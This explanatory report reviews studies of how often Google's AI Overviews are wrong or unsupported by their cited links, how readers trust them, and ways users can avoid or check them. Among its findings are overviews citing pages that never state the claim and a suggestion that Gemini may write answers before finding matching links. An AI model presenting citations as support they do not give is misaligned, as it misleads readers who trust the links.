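These rules exclude the case that opens the New York Times article. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the overview was that there were "no credible reports" of his death, and it appeared directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Hogan died in 2025, so the question could not have been in SimpleQA. Nobody has measured how much the hard questions raise the error rate or how much the ones with stable answers lower it, so the error rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 9%.

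In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says that overviews do better because they draw on search results. The 9% figure fits that claim, but the comparison is loose because, according to The Decoder, Google's search pages were probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3.

The Decoder also points out that the test doesn't compare overviews with ordinary search. Some of the people who got a wrong overview would have got a wrong answer from the top link too. Without that comparison, the test can't show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed than a page of links would.

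### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

Xu and colleagues tested Google's statement that top web results back up what overviews contain. They did not test whether the overviews were true. They ran 55,393 searches from Google's daily lists of trending queries in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into individual claims, about 13 on average. One overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players, yielded separate claims for the city, the venues, the channels and the start time of each day's session. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, where the researchers could retrieve it, and chose one of five labels.

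| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 pm |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| Sources in conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |

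The last three groups make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. The cited pages about Coachella named other ticket sellers and never mentioned AXS, but the claim may still be true. The cited pages about Artemis II contradicted the overview, because they said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Claims that a source contradicts are more likely to be false than claims that no source mentions, but they are less than half as common.

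Unsupported claims are spread unevenly. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews, fewer than half the claims in 2.7%, and none in 64 overviews. If the 11% of claims without support were spread at random across overviews with 13 claims each, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims. Differences in length explain some of the gap between 22% and 41.9%, but many of the unsupported claims are probably concentrated in the same overviews.

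This study and Oumi's found similar rates of full support when measured by whole overviews. Oumi found full support for 44% of correct overviews in February, and Xu and colleagues found it for 42% of all overviews a month or two later. Their headline figures for unsupported content, 56% for Oumi and 11% for Xu and colleagues, differ more because Oumi counted overviews with at least one unsupported claim, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims.

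Xu and colleagues checked both steps of the method against human judgment. Two annotators reviewed 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found that the model had extracted 24 badly. It had also missed 273 facts, so the study leaves out roughly one fact in six. The annotators then re-judged 100 of the verdicts, 20 for each label, and after settling their differences, they agreed with the model on 98. In the other two, the model had rated the support too highly. It made no mistakes on the 60 verdicts of "not mentioned", "contradicted" and "in conflict", so overly strict grading is unlikely to explain the 11%. The sample included only 40 supported verdicts, so the check is weaker evidence of how many unsupported claims the model let through.

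### Weather, school closures and social media

Climate had the lowest support of any topic, with cited pages backing only 48% of claims, but this figure is almost useless for judging accuracy. Most of these searches were for things like "weather today", and Google took the temperatures and wind speeds from live data feeds. The researchers' software fetched the cited pages later, sometimes by days, when the numbers had changed. The grader correctly reported that the pages didn't match the overviews, but the overviews may have been right when they appeared.

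Searches about school closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Support in Jobs & Education was 77%, but it rose to 88% when Xu and colleagues removed 12 overviews about closures and similar local searches. Other everyday facts, such as a shop's hours or a train's status, can also change between the search and the check. When they do, researchers using this method can't tell whether the overview or their copy of the page is out of date.

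The 11% could also be too high because the researchers' software did not read social media pages. It skipped Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites because many of them require a login or block automated visitors. Of the 9,449 claims labelled "not mentioned" or "contradicted", 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all 5,658 claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

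The real rate is probably higher than this lower limit, because not every claim in an overview with a YouTube link comes from the video. The calculation also treats claims that a readable page contradicted as supported, but the study labels a claim "in conflict", and counts it as unsupported, when one source supports it and another contradicts it. If we treat as supported only the claims that no readable page mentioned, the rate is about 6.7%.

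### A newer test, on health questions

Agnoli and colleagues collected overviews between September 16 and 18, 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions that OpenAI published. Each question comes with a scoring list written by physicians. The typical question was 31 words long, much longer than most searches. Of the questions, 96.4% produced an overview.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against the lists. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores are not error rates, because completeness measures what an answer leaves out, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were also for missing content. A general criterion required that an answer contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews to which it applied met it. But physicians had also listed specific false or harmful claims to watch for, and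 22.2% of the overviews with such a warning on their list made at least one of those claims.

The difference between those last two figures is also relevant outside medicine. A grader who asks in general whether an answer contains mistakes will miss some that a specialist would look for. In the same way, someone who knows that a business changed its Friday hours last month will catch a wrong closing time that looks fine to everyone else.

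The links supported the overviews less often than in the other studies. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues raised the estimate to 56.7% to correct for the model's strictness, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no link.

| Study | Type of question | What a claim had to match | Claims supported |
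| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | The full text of any page the overview cited | 89% |
| Oumi | Hard trivia | The passages that the links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health, often long and detailed | A page cited for that statement | 57%, after correction |

The differences in the third column probably explain much of the spread. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if the evidence appeared anywhere in eight or so cited pages. Oumi checked only the linked passages, so a fact two paragraphs further down the page would count as unsupported. The subject can't explain all of the spread, since support in Xu's Health category was 95%, the highest of any topic. However, that category had only 74 overviews, and the searches were simpler.

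Surprisingly, overviews whose linked pages backed their statements scored no better against the physicians' lists than the rest, and the 320 overviews without links did as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be answering largely from what it learned in training, or that it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages, but they couldn't test either idea. Both would fit Oumi's finding that the newer model was right more often while its links supported its answers less.

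The same may not hold for local facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training. If the linked pages don't give a fête's start time, the time in the overview may have come from an unlinked page or been a guess.

A July 2026 test covered inaccurate answers but focused mainly on safety. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. The rating also reflects homework answers, instructions for deepfakes and replies to young people in crisis, so it doesn't measure how often the overviews are wrong. Google disputes the findings.

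### Do better sources help?

Xu and colleagues found that how reputable an overview's sources were was largely unrelated to how well they supported its claims. For example, an overview can cite a careful newspaper for a claim the newspaper never made.

The sources were mostly decent. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, the sites linked in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But few people read the whole first page, and the top ordinary result scored higher on average than the top link in the overview, 0.78 against 0.74. Ordinary results were also slightly ahead across the top three links.

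For health questions, the pages cited in overviews may be weaker sources than the ordinary search results. Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited pages with the top five ordinary results and found that the ordinary results scored slightly better on four of six criteria, such as whether a page came from a qualified author or an official body. Overviews cited commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and hospitals and government services less often.

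### Overviews compared with featured snippets

Google has said that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when both appear. The researchers searched Google for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care on April 8 and 9, 2025, most taken from real Bing searches. Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and snippets for about a third, with both appearing in 322 searches.

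The overview and the snippet were inconsistent in about a third of those 322 cases. For the highlighted text alone, which is all a hurried reader may see, the share rose to 41%. Most of the disagreements were about numbers. For questions that began with "when", 57.4% of the pairs gave numbers or times that didn't match.

That last figure is the closest any of these studies comes to an error rate for dates and times, but the researchers recorded only whether the two answers agreed, not which was right. Many of the questions were about when babies reach some stage, and two sources can reasonably give different ranges. The "when" result also rests on at most 66 pairs, because only 35% of the 186 "when" questions in the main sample had a snippet.

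Direct contradictions are more informative because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. For example, a food can't be both safe and unsafe. Contradictions occurred in 11.1% of the pairs for yes-or-no questions, so if Google is right that the two features are equally accurate, each was wrong on at least 5.6% of these questions. But there were at most six contradictory pairs, and the Gemini model that produced them has long been out of use.

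Hu and colleagues also found 157 finished overviews that Google had hidden from readers but left in the code of some results pages. Where the page also had a snippet, only 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also strayed from the question far more often. Google's quality check evidently catches some bad overviews after the model has written them. But many of the hidden overviews were about abortion or vaccines, so Google may have withheld them as much for their subject as for their quality.

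### How often an overview appears

The chance of seeing a wrong overview also depends on how often searches produce one. Xu and colleagues measured this rate at 13.7%, or 16.0% when each distinct query counts equally, so that searches that trended for days don't dominate.

The share of searches that produced an overview varied widely with their wording and length. Searches that began with a question word produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all other searches. The rate was 72.6% for searches beginning with "when" and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". Two-word searches had the lowest rate of any length, at 3.4%, while searches of six words or more had a rate of 58.1%. Someone who types "library hours" is therefore much less likely to see an overview than someone who types "when does the library close on Saturday".

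Trending searches are also an unusual sample. More than half were about sport, where overviews appeared for 9.8% of searches. The figure for Food & Drink was 24.6%, but from only 289 searches. The overall rate also jumped to 32.1% on April 2, the day of the Artemis II launch. In the studies of baby care and health, where nearly all searches were full questions, overviews usually appeared.

The content of an overview changes from one search to the next, so most users see a different version from the one a study recorded. Xu and colleagues compared the same searches on different dates and found that an overview nearly always appeared on both dates or on neither. But when both searches produced one, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and on average only about 16% of the links in the two overviews appeared in both.

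### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

The most widely repeated claim from the Oumi test is the New York Times's estimate that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on more than five trillion Google searches a year. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) uses the same reasoning to call a 10% error rate "a massive concern".

Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. The number of wrong answers depends on how many of those searches show an overview and how many of those overviews are wrong. News reports have made very different assumptions about how many searches show an overview, usually without stating them.

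| Searches assumed to show an overview | Assumed error rate | Wrong overviews an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

The first row matches TechSpot's figure, which holds only if every search produces an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a yearly total of up to 225 billion, which implies the figure in the third row. The last row uses Xu and colleagues' rate for how often searches trigger an overview, and its figure is about an eighth of TechSpot's.

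The first two rows are certainly too high, because many searches show no overview. The last is more plausible, but it is still an extrapolation. It multiplies an error rate for hard trivia by the rate at which trending American searches trigger overviews, then applies the result to all Google searches worldwide. The two rates may also be related. Long questions produce more overviews than short ones, and if they also produce more errors, the true total would be higher than the product of the two averages.

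Properly measuring how often the overviews are wrong would require a random sample of actual searches, the overview people saw for each, and a reliable answer to compare it with. Only Google can draw that sample. The resulting error rate would still include wrong answers that people scrolled past.

If the errors were spread evenly among the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, 51 million an hour would come to about 15 wrong overviews per person each month, and 7 million an hour would come to about two. Even two can matter if one of them is about the last train home.

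### The missing figures for event times and recipes

None of these studies gives an error rate for event times, opening hours or recipes. SimpleQA leaves out facts that change. The 98,020 claims in the Xu study include many start times, such as the one in the NFL Draft example, but the published results group claims by topic rather than by kind of fact. They also measure whether the linked pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true.

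The study is an even weaker test of recipes. It included only 71 Food & Drink overviews, and the researchers told the model that extracted the claims to leave out advice and instructions. "Bake for 20 minutes" is an instruction, so a wrong baking time might never have reached the grader. Even if it had, a recipe merged from several pages could score 100%, because each of its figures appears on one of the cited pages.

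A small study could measure the error rate for event times without much difficulty. Researchers could choose a few hundred local events, ring the organisers for the start times, and run the searches the same day. They would also need to save the linked pages immediately to avoid the problem that spoiled the weather results.

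## Do readers notice the errors?

In the most relevant experiment so far, more than half of the people who searched with a wrong overview on the page gave the wrong answer. Little about an overview prompts readers to doubt it. It comes first on the page, in fluent sentences that rarely express uncertainty, and the links beside it suggest that the answer has support. The notice that it may include mistakes is small, and readers often have to click to see it.

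### The warning notice

Google has changed the wording and position of this notice several times. In February 2024, while the feature was still a test, it read "Generative AI is experimental". Microsoft's *Google Search*, a page from a collection of design examples, praises that notice for making the system's limits clear. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them on real users.

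By May 2025 Google's notice had changed to "AI responses may include mistakes", and in the "Is it 2025?" overviews users had to click "Show more" to see it. That November Google tested a larger notice at the bottom of the overview. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025), it read "Double-check important information" and suggested looking in several places.

The larger notice had not become standard by early 2026, at least for health searches. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the Guardian found no disclaimer in the part of the overview that readers see first. According to the version in the Irish Examiner, the notice appeared only after readers clicked "Show more", below all the extra advice, in smaller and lighter type. Google did not deny this, but replied that overviews often include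 advice to seek medical attention in the text itself. An overview about a shop's hours has no such advice to make up for a hidden notice.

How much of an overview readers see without a click now depends partly on the device. In August 2026 Google confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable that some overviews open in full automatically. Android Authority's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026) found this only on desktop computers, where the answer could fill the whole browser window. On phones, the overview still stopped at a button. If the notice still comes last, desktop readers can now scroll to it in some overviews, while phone users have to tap first.

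Many readers probably don't notice the errors. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026) reports that 30 people using a search engine for social science literature rarely expanded the AI summaries. Google's users may behave differently, but someone who has already found a closing time in an overview has even less reason to expand it.

### Experiments with wrong answers

In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Participants searched as they liked, then answered yes or no. One group saw only ordinary links. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers set up to give the wrong answer to anyone who searched for the medical question directly. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but wouldn't answer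 the question.

| | Links only | Links and a wrong overview | Links, a wrong overview and the coach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the right answer | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview lowered the share of right answers by about 23 percentage points. After adjusting for the topic and how familiar people were with it, the odds of a right answer were about a quarter of those in the links-only group. People's confidence hardly changed, so those misled by the overview had little sense that anything was wrong.

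Across all three groups, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that opening a page corrects the error, because careful people may open more pages, and the group that opened the most saw no wrong overview.

The experiment had no group with a correct overview, so it measured the harm from a wrong one, not the effect of overviews in general. A third of the people with ordinary links also got the answer wrong. Two of the three treatments don't work, but results containing only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those containing only a "no", and people strongly preferred to click on the "yes" results. A search for a library's closing time has no such slant, though most people who search for it have no idea of the answer either.

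The coach's effect is unclear. Its group did better than the group with only the overview and worse than the group with plain links, but the second difference was not statistically significant. People spent about three minutes talking to the coach, and one told it, "This isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you." The time spent talking may be why they opened so few pages.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an older experiment in which people used an AI search tool for a more everyday task, comparing cars. The tool listed a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it confused the seats-up and seats-down measurements. The figure should have looked odd, yet participants were unlikely to ask a follow-up question about it. The September 1 date for Alaska's snipe season was a similar error, but it didn't look odd.

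Chatbot users can be as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was no lower when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) than when they agreed with a right one (5.97), though there were too few cases for the difference to mean much.

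### Links, warnings and expressions of doubt

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the design of AI answers. Li and Aral took answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches on public affairs, such as gun control and inflation, and showed them to 4,927 American adults, varying the presentation but not the text. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table compares each version with a plain AI answer.

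| Presentation | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled as ordinary search results | +0.04 |
| With reference links | +0.09 |
| With uncertain passages highlighted | −0.16 |
| With Google's explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 |

Broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones, though the effect was tiny, at less than a tenth of a point. Readers who feel reassured by links are reacting to their presence, not to what the pages contain.

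The explanation made no measurable difference on average. It included both the weaknesses of AI answers and the claim that "high quality web results" greatly reduce them, and these two messages may have cancelled out. A short, blunt warning might do better. Gregory quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, as telling the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust", but that is an expert's judgment and not a test of Google's notice.

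Highlighting had the largest effect in the table. It lowered trust even when green highlights for high confidence appeared alongside orange ones for low confidence. In the car experiment, people were more likely to follow up the cargo figure when a colour marked it as uncertain. But they rated the search experience 3.9 when only uncertain figures were marked and 3.7 when high-confidence figures were marked too, compared with 4.2 without colours. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to leave the colours out.

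A reply's wording can affect whether people check it. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University described one of his experiments, in which participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. They never saw the answer, so they had only the tone to go on. Nearly 90% relied on the reply when the opening expressed certainty, while about 90% chose to look the answer up when it expressed doubt.

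This suggests that an overview beginning "I'm not sure this is the current date" would send many readers to the organiser's page. The warning would help only if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. If it appeared on every answer, people would soon skip it, much as they skip the present notice. Highlighting uncertain passages can also mislead readers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a test with questions from the American law school entrance exam, people who saw such highlighting became more confident in their wrong decisions than in their right ones.

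In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages about disputed health issues. The AI summaries moved attitudes towards the views they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do. This is only indirect evidence about everyday errors, because changing someone's attitude is different from giving them a wrong date.

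### How often people click

The best public data on real searches comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). An app recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google searches. When a results page had an AI overview, people clicked a source in the overview on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. Without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

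In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same data further. They found that the differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. In their model, the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher with an overview for keyword searches, but only 20% to 30% higher for searches that began with a question word. People who type a question often stop after one page even without an overview, perhaps because they want one short answer.

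The data can't show that overviews caused these differences. The randomised field experiment, covered below with browser extensions, addresses that question. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The analysis counted only the first three cited links, and phones may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

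The 1% figure shows that people hardly use the links that Google provides to support its answers, but it doesn't measure how many answers they checked. After about 65% of visits to pages with an overview, people ran another Google search or went to a site that wasn't among the links. Some of them may have typed in the library's own address. Someone who phoned the library would count as having ended the session, even though phoning was the best way to check.

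### Why everyday facts escape checking

Readers cannot tell whether a closing time is wrong just by looking at it. An answer like "5 pm" is too short to contain a weak argument or strange style that might make them suspicious.

The stakes also seem too low to justify a check, even when checking would save time on average. If a check takes 20 seconds and always finds the error, and a wasted trip takes half an hour, checking saves time whenever more than about one overview in 90 is wrong. The true rate for opening hours is unknown but could easily be higher than that. A reader who skips the check may therefore lose time on average, but each trip that goes well makes skipping it seem sensible. At an error rate of 5%, a person who relied on one overview a week would go about 20 weeks between mistakes.

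Readers never discover some errors. If the overview gives a library's closing time as 8 pm when it is actually 5, a reader who goes in the evening finds the door locked. But if the library is open until 8 and the overview gives 5, the reader stays at home and never learns of the error.

Google (2024) wrote that people have "never been shy about pointing out oddities or errors" in its search results, but people can only point out the errors they notice.

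### Distrust and behaviour

Many people say they don't trust the summaries, which might mean they check them. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a survey of 5,153 American adults from August 2025. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 6% trusted them "a lot", while 46% had little or no trust in them. Yet 72% found them at least somewhat useful, so many people must find the summaries useful without trusting them much. In a YouGov survey of 1,167 adults in February 2025, only 21% wanted AI summaries to be the default way of presenting results.

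Many people still read the AI summaries at the top of search results. When Pew asked in February 2026 whether they ever did, 60% said yes. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* puts the share at 72% for adults under 30 and 38% for those aged 65 and over. The surveys covered all search engines and counted anyone who had read even one summary.

EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* reports that 49% of adults in a May 2025 survey by the marketing firm Fractl said they still check traditional links when they use AI search tools. The click rate in Pew's browsing data is much lower, but both findings can be true because Pew's data counts visits rather than people, and someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check. Still, if half of all users checked most of their answers through the links,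 clicks would have been far more common.

Distrust of AI in general also seems to have little effect on how people judge a particular answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, labelling the same text as AI-generated lowered trust by only 0.04 points. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, sees "a dose of wishful thinking" in this. He says in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that people accept that some overviews are wrong but assume theirs is right. A better test would record the same people's trust and clicks, then ask what they did about each answer.

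Toubia thinks that users bear part of the blame, since companies already tell them to check. But according to Oxford Law Blogs, a Munich court rejected the defence that users have a duty to verify an overview, because the text reads as a complete answer and carries no visible warning. The overview in that case had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that none of the cited sources made that connection. A reader who followed every link would have found no support for the claim, but might not have found anything that contradicted it.

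## How can a user avoid or check an overview without installing anything?

Google has no setting that turns AI Overviews off. People who don't want them can ask for a results page without one, word their searches so that one is less likely to appear, or use another search engine.

### Google's settings

Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, compares overviews to knowledge panels and states that such features "cannot be turned off". Google was rearranging its Search settings in 2026 but did not add an off switch. Corbett (2026) found none in October, in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, and Tangermann (2026) complained on November 8 that there was still none, in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*.

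Some of Google's other controls can easily be mistaken for a way to turn off overviews. The "AI in Search" switch in Labs, where Google lets people try new features, covers only experiments. At the end of November 2026, Google added a way to opt out of AI training, which Washenko (2026) described in *Google is adding a new way to opt out* as a chance to keep your search history without giving Google more data. Schwartz (2026) gives the wording in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History* as "Allow review of saved media to help improve Google AI". Unticking that box affects what Google learns from a user but does not remove the overviews. A third control, which 9to5Google covered in June, is for website owners who want to keep their pages out of AI answers.

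Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* includes an early list of questions and answers in which Google explained why users can't turn overviews off. Google wrote that it had tested overviews extensively and that its goal was to help people find information. Those are reasons to offer overviews, but not to prevent users from turning them off.

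In November 2026 the refusal became a political dispute over schools. Google announced that Gemini tools and Search would both be off for pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on. According to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), an Associated Press story, a school that rejected the AI tools would lose Search too. Mir (2026) writes in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* that Google has separated Search from its other AI tools, but that Search still comes with AI. A school that doesn't want overviews therefore has to give up Google Search, as Carrillo (2026) reported for NPR in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*

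Google's Web filter gives anyone a results page without an overview, but that page also lacks other useful features. Google doesn't offer a page that leaves out only the overview. Its claim in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* is hard to reconcile with the filter. Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that Los Angeles schools have used another company's app to block overviews. Mir, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants "set-and-forget controls" for everyone.

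### The Web filter and udm=14

The workarounds on Google differ in their side effects and in how good the evidence for them is.

| Workaround | Side effects | Evidence that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the Web filter | Removes panels and top news stories too | Google documents it |
| Make udm=14 the browser's default | The same, on every search from the address bar | Corbett was using it in October 2026 |
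| Add "-ai" to the search | Removes pages that contain the word "AI" | Corbett calls it reliable but gives no count |
| Add a swear word | May bring up less suitable pages | Anecdote only |
| Type keywords instead of a question | Few | Keyword searches produce far fewer overviews, but some still do |

The Web filter is the only method that Google recommends. After a search, the user selects "Web" in the row that also contains Images, News and Videos, or looks for it under "More". The filter limits the page to text links, so no AI summary appears. 9to5Google (2024) reported that it launched in May 2024, alongside AI Overviews.

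This can be a poor choice for someone who wants a shop's closing time, because the panel with the shop's hours presumably disappears along with the overview, and that panel often has the best answer on the page. It may be better to stay on the ordinary page, scroll past the overview and read the panel.

The address of a Google results page contains the search words followed by various codes. One of these codes, udm=14, selects the Web filter, so adding "&udm=14" to the end of the address does the same job as clicking on "Web". A browser can also add the code automatically. Corbett gives these steps for Chrome on a computer:

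1. Open "Search engine" in Chrome's settings, scroll to "Site search" and click "Add".
2. Type any name, and repeat it in the "Shortcut" field.
3. Paste `{google:baseURL}search?q=%s&udm=14` into the last field and save. Chrome will replace `%s` with the search words.
4. Click the three dots beside the new entry, which may be under "Additional sites", and choose "Make default".

Searches from the address bar will then open on the Web page. After changing the setting, Corbett noticed that the address bar also suggested far fewer searches and no longer worked as a calculator. The setting doesn't affect searches in the Google app. Anyone who misses a panel can get it back for a single search by clicking "All".

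According to an older 9to5Google guide, the same method should work in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, which share Chrome's underlying software. For Firefox, and for Chrome on Android phones, the guide recommends TenBlueLinks, a site that helps set the filter as the default. 9to5Google found no easy method for Apple's Safari. Consumer Reports suggests UDM14, a website that sends any search straight to Google's Web page and should work in any browser. Some browser extensions apply the same filter automatically.

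### Changing the search terms

Adding "-ai" to a search tends to remove the overview, and both Corbett and a library guide from Macalester College recommend it. A hyphen directly before a word tells Google to leave out pages that contain it, but that doesn't fully explain why the overview disappears, because an overview isn't a web page. Google may show fewer overviews when a search excludes a word, whatever the word is. If so, the trick is a side effect that Google could remove without notice.

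The trick can also hide useful pages. A search for the opening hours of an Ai Weiwei exhibition would leave out nearly every page about the exhibition. A festival's programme might drop out of the results because it lists a talk on AI.

Some users add a swear word instead, as in "what time does the damn library close". This could plausibly work because Google tries to keep overviews off explicit topics, but the only evidence is people's reports that it worked for them. A few such reports prove little, because the content of overviews varies so much between searches and some searches never produce one. A mild word may not count as explicit, and a stronger one may bring up explicit pages the user doesn't want.

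There is better evidence for rephrasing a question as keywords, since Xu and colleagues found far fewer overviews on searches that didn't begin with a question word. A search such as "library hours" also still shows the panel with the hours. But Xu and colleagues didn't run the same request in both forms, and people may use questions and keywords to search for different things, so rewording a particular search may make less difference than their figures suggest.

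Rephrasing a question can change whether an overview appears. Android Authority found that only one of "Is it 2025?" and "What year is it?" produced an overview, but nobody could have predicted which one from the wording.

When searching for an event, it helps to include the year and the full name of the place. This may not prevent an overview, but it can make the search step more likely to pick this year's page.

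### Other search engines

DuckDuckGo is a free, ad-supported search engine that shows AI answers for some searches by default. In *Optional AI*, DuckDuckGo promises that users can turn off or tune down every AI feature. It also has a separate No-AI search page, which works without changing any settings. DuckDuckGo describes this page as the same search without any AI features, and the page also filters AI-generated images out of image results by default.

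Unlike Google, the paid search engine Kagi writes a summary only when the user asks for one, using a feature called Quick Answer that includes links, according to *Six search engines worth trying now that Google isn’t really Google anymore* (2026). This suits people who occasionally find overviews useful. AARP lists Startpage, Brave and Dogpile as search engines people can use without AI summaries, though Brave users may have to change a setting.

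CivAI's *How to*, a guide from a nonprofit, rates the results of several alternative search engines as comparable to Google's or better, though that will depend on what people search for. You can test one by looking up a few local shops and events whose times you already know. Changing search engines gets rid of Google's summary, but any search engine can still list last year's event programme first.

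There is no reliable figure for how many people have left Google because of overviews. The closest is a poll in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* (Singh, 2026), where 64% of voters wanted fewer AI features, 26% wanted better controls and 2% wanted more AI. But the poll had only 104 voters, all visitors to a technology site, and it was about their preferences, not which search engine they used. Singh also mentions that Google's search had suggested DuckDuckGo to someone who wanted to avoid AI.

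### Checking an overview

Google's help page advises readers to check important information in more than one place, click the supporting links and ask several versions of the question. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, but matching answers are weak evidence of accuracy because each search may have led to the same old page.

The links need checking too. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told AARP that they can make matters worse by giving readers "a false sense of validity". A link supports the answer only if the page states the fact and comes from someone who would know.

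Suppose the fictional town of Larkford, Indiana, holds a lantern festival every February. In 2026 the parade began at 6 pm on Saturday, February 14. In 2027 it will begin at 5 pm on Saturday, February 13. A woman in Chicago, two hours away by car, searches for "when does the Larkford lantern parade start". The overview gives the time as "6:00 PM on Saturday" and links to the festival's website and a travel blog.

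She starts with the organiser's own page. The overview's link opens last year's programme, so she goes to the site's home page and finds the new one. If the home page hadn't helped, she could have typed "site:" and the festival's web address before her search words, which restricts the results to that website, according to Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?* If she isn't sure the site is official, she can check whether the town council links to it.

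Next she confirms the year, the place and the time zone. The old programme is headed "Saturday, February 14", with no year, but a calendar shows that February 14 falls on a Sunday in 2027. This check works for most annual events, because a date moves to a different weekday each year. The address on the new programme is in Indiana, so it is for the right Larkford.

Larkford keeps Eastern time, an hour ahead of Chicago, so the parade starts at 4 pm Chicago time and she needs to leave by 2 pm. If she had believed the overview and forgotten the time zone, she would have left at 4 pm and arrived at 7 pm Larkford time. She would have been two hours late, one hour because of the old programme and one because of the time zone.

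She then looks for the stated fact on the linked page. She uses her browser's "find" command to search the travel blog for "parade", and finds that the blog mentions the parade but gives no time. The new programme lists the gates opening at 4 pm and the parade starting at 5 pm. She reads the whole line so that she doesn't mistake the gate time for the parade time.

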